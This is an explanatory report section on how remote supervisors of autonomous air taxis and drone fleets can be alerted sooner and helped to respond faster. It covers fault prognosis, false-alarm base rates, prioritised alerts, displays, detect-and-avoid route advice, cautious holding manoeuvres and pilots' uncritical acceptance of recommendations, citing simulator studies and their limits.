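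The EU's 2024 operating rules for air taxis cover only those with a pilot on board, so they do not specify what a remote supervisor of a passenger-carrying aircraft must be able to do.

Developers have divided the work between automation and people in different ways. Ljungren and McLaughlin automated the responses to common problems but still required an operator who was always ready to take over, and a second person who could step in. They expected that one operator could supervise more drones if the aircraft could also detect obstacles, people and traffic that doesn't broadcast its position by themselves. Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan cargo plane, has flight-tested a system that combines ACAS Xu with radar to help a remote pilot avoid traffic.

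Wisk plans to carry passengers without a pilot on board and have supervisors on the ground oversee several air taxis each. EHang's two-seat EH216-S, which Chinese regulators certified in 2023, flies preset routes supervised by a command centre. In both designs, the aircraft must handle a rotor failure near the ground by itself. The supervisor acts more like a dispatcher, who can delay a flight, change its destination or stop the fleet.

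## Alerts and displays that shorten the supervisor's response

When onboard automation handles the first seconds of an emergency, a supervisor may still have to choose a landing site, reroute other aircraft or notice a problem that the software has missed. Designers can give the supervisor more time with earlier warnings and help them respond faster with better displays.

In the earlier icing example, the alarm sounded after 15 minutes, when power had risen to 90%. If software had instead warned the supervisor as soon as it expected power to reach 90% within 10 minutes, the warning would have come after 5 minutes, at 70%. A display that immediately brought up the right aircraft might save 5 or 10 seconds. The early warning gains 10 minutes, but only because ice builds up gradually.

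### Warnings before a failure

Trend monitoring tracks how a measurement changes instead of waiting for it to cross a limit. Fault prognosis goes further and estimates how long a component will keep working. In its simplest form,

time left = (limit − current value) / rate of change

The overheating motor in the earlier example was 20 degrees below its limit and had 5 minutes left. If the measurements are noisy and the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 6 degrees a minute, the motor may have anywhere from about 3 to 10 minutes. Software that assumes the fastest plausible warming will warn in time, but it will also raise alarms about motors that would never have overheated.

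To detect a worrying trend, the software needs a baseline of normal behaviour. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) designed a system that compares an iced aircraft's behaviour with that of a clean one. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then estimates how severe the icing is. Its estimates were almost always accurate in simulated flights, but the researchers took its training data from the same 230 simulations they used to test it, so it would probably do worse on a real aircraft.

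Such a system would help a remote supervisor more than a pilot on board, because most remote supervisors cannot look for ice themselves. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it.

Prognosis can also show how an air taxi's options shrink. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft* (2025) calculates how much power a battery can supply for a chosen cruise time while keeping enough for the landing. Simpler calculations that ignored the battery's temperature limit or the needs of an emergency landing overestimated the available power. A supervisor who relied on these overestimates might choose a landing site the aircraft could not safely reach.

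Other methods check for wear before it causes an emergency. *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) estimates battery ageing from voltage, current and temperature, so that an operator can replace a weak battery between flights. Software can also detect a damaged propeller in flight. But *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested fault detection on hovering drones or short flights. Those tests give little indication of how often gusts and hard turns would cause false alarms.

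### Ten false alarms for each real one

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a certain emergency occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and a detector catches 99% of cases but raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours, it raises 10 false alarms and 0.99 true ones on average. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

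Catching every emergency would barely change this figure. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference.

| False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| One per 1,000 flight hours | 9% |
| One per 10,000 flight hours | 50% |
| One per 100,000 flight hours | 91% |

A supervisor who watches 20 aircraft for eight hours covers 160 flight hours per shift. They would get a false alarm about every six shifts and a true one about every 63 shifts. If each aircraft had ten such detectors for different faults, the supervisor would get more than one false alarm per shift.

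People respond less to alarms that are usually wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while watching for traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, they complied with alerts less often and did better at the flying task. Ignoring a doubtful alarm can therefore be a sensible use of limited attention, but not when the alarm is real. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites hospital research in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid and staff responded more slowly to real ones.

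Air traffic controllers also receive many false or unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false.

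A high false-alarm rate does not always slow people down. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts from actual operations, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert because they were already watching the traffic and could judge it themselves. A supervisor who learns of a problem only from the alert cannot do this, so false alarms are more likely to slow their response.

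The best alarm threshold depends on how much time the emergency leaves. If waiting 2 more seconds for extra measurements eliminated nine out of ten false alarms, half of the remaining alarms would be real. The delay would be worthwhile for a slowly draining battery but not for a failed rotor.

### Which problem to announce first

When several aircraft need help, the order and length of alerts also matter. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch four simulated drones on a screen with 24 changing numbers. Three or four numbers became critical in each 17-second scene, and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand covered some of the coming problems.

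For one group, a voice announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems occurred. When there was no time left to speak, it only beeped. For the other group, software used a model of what the participant already knew. It gave priority to problems that the briefing had not covered, and shortened an alert to "battery low" if the participant could probably work out which drone had the problem.

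With the short, selective alerts, participants caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% with the full alerts. They also clicked correctly about half a second sooner with the selective alerts than with full alerts from the same software. The main advantage came late in each scene, when the full alerts had used up the speaking time. Participants then caught only 47% of problems with the full alerts, compared with 90% with the selective ones.

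The selective software changed the choice of problems, their order and the wording all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change helped. Short alerts may work less well with more aircraft. When an alert could refer to three problems at once, participants caught only 73% of them. Participants only had to click on a number, whereas a supervisor would also have to choose a remedy.

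Software could choose visual highlights in a similar way. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to highlight important drone data that the supervisor had probably not seen. They penalized the program for each highlight so that it would not show too many. It often chose well but sometimes failed to highlight a critical problem. The researchers have so far tested it only on simulated supervisors.

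Vibration can convey part of an alert when the screen is already crowded. Bragg and colleagues report a simulator study in which 24 pilots received vibrating cues about the start, location and severity of icing. They call the results promising but give no response times.

### Opening the affected aircraft

When an alert occurs, the display can automatically open the view of the affected aircraft, so the supervisor does not have to search for it, and show a summary such as "Drone 4: battery failing, cannot cross lake, turn within 40 seconds". Saving even 5 seconds could give a disengaged supervisor enough time to help the air taxi that lost power in cruise.

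Focusing a display on one aircraft can hide the others. An early version of *FleetScape*, a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, automatically centred the view on a selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots could focus on the drone sooner but lost their sense of the wider mission. The designers switched to a gentler zoom and kept a separate map of the whole fleet in view. The six pilots who tested the final version maintained their awareness with about 5 to 10 drones. With more drones, they mostly waited for problems to appear. The test did not establish how many seconds the display saved.

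The summary has to be short. Remote boat operators who worked with Christensen and colleagues preferred brief phrases to dense text. They also wanted warnings to appear in the camera view so they didn't have to look back and forth between it and the map. These preferences come from only five test runs.

### NASA's assistant for four drones

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested software that alerts the supervisor and recommends a response. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In each scenario, either one drone's battery drained unusually fast or the weather reduced visibility for all four.

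The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as returning to base, and selected it on the screen for the pilot to approve. Without the assistant, pilots had the same commands but had to notice the problem and choose a command themselves.

| Problem | Assistant | Pilots who acted | Average time to first action |
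|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fault | No | 2 of 10 | 77.5 seconds |
| Battery fault | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43 seconds |
| Poor visibility | No | 5 of 10 | 66.8 seconds |
| Poor visibility | Yes | 10 of 10 | 33.5 seconds |

The number of pilots who acted is stronger evidence than the average times, which exclude pilots who did not act. The 43-second average covers only five of the ten pilots. The assistant mainly kept pilots from missing the problem altogether, which matters because a problem can take much longer to be noticed than it would spend waiting in a queue.

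The pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust were not significantly different with the assistant than without it. Nine of the ten followed its recommendations, and the tenth acted before receiving one. But the researchers had scripted the alerts to match the problems, so the study cannot show whether pilots would have rejected bad advice.

### Showing a route instead of headings to avoid

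Displays can also make it easier to choose a manoeuvre. In NASA's earlier experiments, coloured bands that marked unsafe headings reduced losses of well clear, but the pilot still had to pick a heading. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared the bands produced by ACAS Xu with a display that draws a complete route around the other aircraft.

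Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of two encounters with each of two displays, one showing a route and the other showing bands. Eight preferred the route, and one had no preference. They also rated the route system as more competent and trustworthy. Their situation awareness was about the same with both displays. They picked the correct drawing of the two flight paths 81% of the time with the route and 78% with the bands.

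The videos may have put the bands at a disadvantage. The simulated pilot always turned to the nearest safe heading and then back towards the original course, which caused repeated turns and, in one encounter, left the two drones flying side by side. Several participants said they would have turned the other way, but they could not control the aircraft. The study therefore measured preferences and did not test whether the route display makes pilots faster or safer.

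The route system also gave advice earlier, starting the first turn at least 160 seconds before the predicted collision, compared with about 100 seconds for the bands. This may be too early in controlled airspace, since controllers in the NASA study thought even 120 seconds was too soon. The system also needs both aircraft's intended routes, so it would not work for a light aircraft that doesn't share its route.

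### Buying time with a cautious manoeuvre

An aircraft can also give its supervisor more time by acting cautiously while the supervisor assesses the situation. A drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a newly closed area 400 metres ahead will arrive in 20 seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared to a speed of 5 metres per second, it will arrive in about 75 seconds. Unlike a fully automatic recovery, slowing down leaves the main decision to the supervisor.

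The boat safeguard built by Christensen and colleagues works this way. It relies on a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, and has five steps:

1. An alert reports that something unusual is ahead.
2. Software finds the open water in the camera picture and draws numbered paths across it.
3. The model chooses one path, or tells the boat to stay where it is, and gives a short reason.
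4. The boat follows the path slowly.
5. The remote operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

Choosing a path is the difficult step because the right one may depend on what an object means, such as a small flag that may indicate divers in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the best model chose a path 68% of the time that most human judges found acceptable, compared with 45% for always holding position. It took 16 seconds, while a faster model took less than 7 seconds and chose an acceptable path 60% of the time.

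The researchers also ran the system five times on a real boat, triggering the alerts by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. Newer models may be faster and more accurate than these 2025 ones, but a system that chose an unacceptable path in a third of scenes would need a dependable backup. An aircraft could follow a fixed rule to slow down or circle immediately, and use the slower model only to suggest what to do next. Slowing down or circling still uses energy, so this works badly when the emergency is a nearly empty battery.

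### Accepting a recommendation without checking it

A recommendation saves time partly because the supervisor does not have to work out the answer, but this also makes a wrong answer easy to accept. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots different versions of a system for choosing a diversion airport. In one scenario, Hamburg had closed and the system recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other flights that would also divert there.

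Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had a plain table of airports. The pilots had been told that the system used only the information in its table, so knowing about this limitation did not reliably keep them from overlooking the traffic.

The recommendations did not always save time. After an engine failure, pilots who received them decided about 85 seconds faster on average than pilots with the plain table. In a medical emergency, they were no faster, partly because they had to check the advice. The fastest pilots in that scenario had also been able to plan ahead with the system during normal flight, so the recommendation often confirmed a choice they had already prepared. With only eight pilots in each group, the time differences are uncertain.

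In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that described the ice, others had one that told them what to do, and the rest had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than those without one, especially if it gave commands.

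The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A display that lets a supervisor accept a suggested landing site with one click but requires six to choose another encourages them to accept the suggestion. Showing two or three sites side by side, with the reason for each, would make it easier to reject a suggestion, but the supervisor would need more time to read the display.

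The supervisor has time for this extra reading when they have minutes to respond. If they have only 3 seconds to approve a landing site, they cannot check it properly, and waiting for their approval adds delay but does little to improve the decision. A recommendation for such an emergency has to be reliable enough for the aircraft to follow without approval.

Some failures happen too suddenly for any of these aids to help. A trend monitor would have had nothing to detect before the VX4's propeller blade came off, and a small drone that loses a rotor in a hover can tip over before anyone can respond, however good the display.
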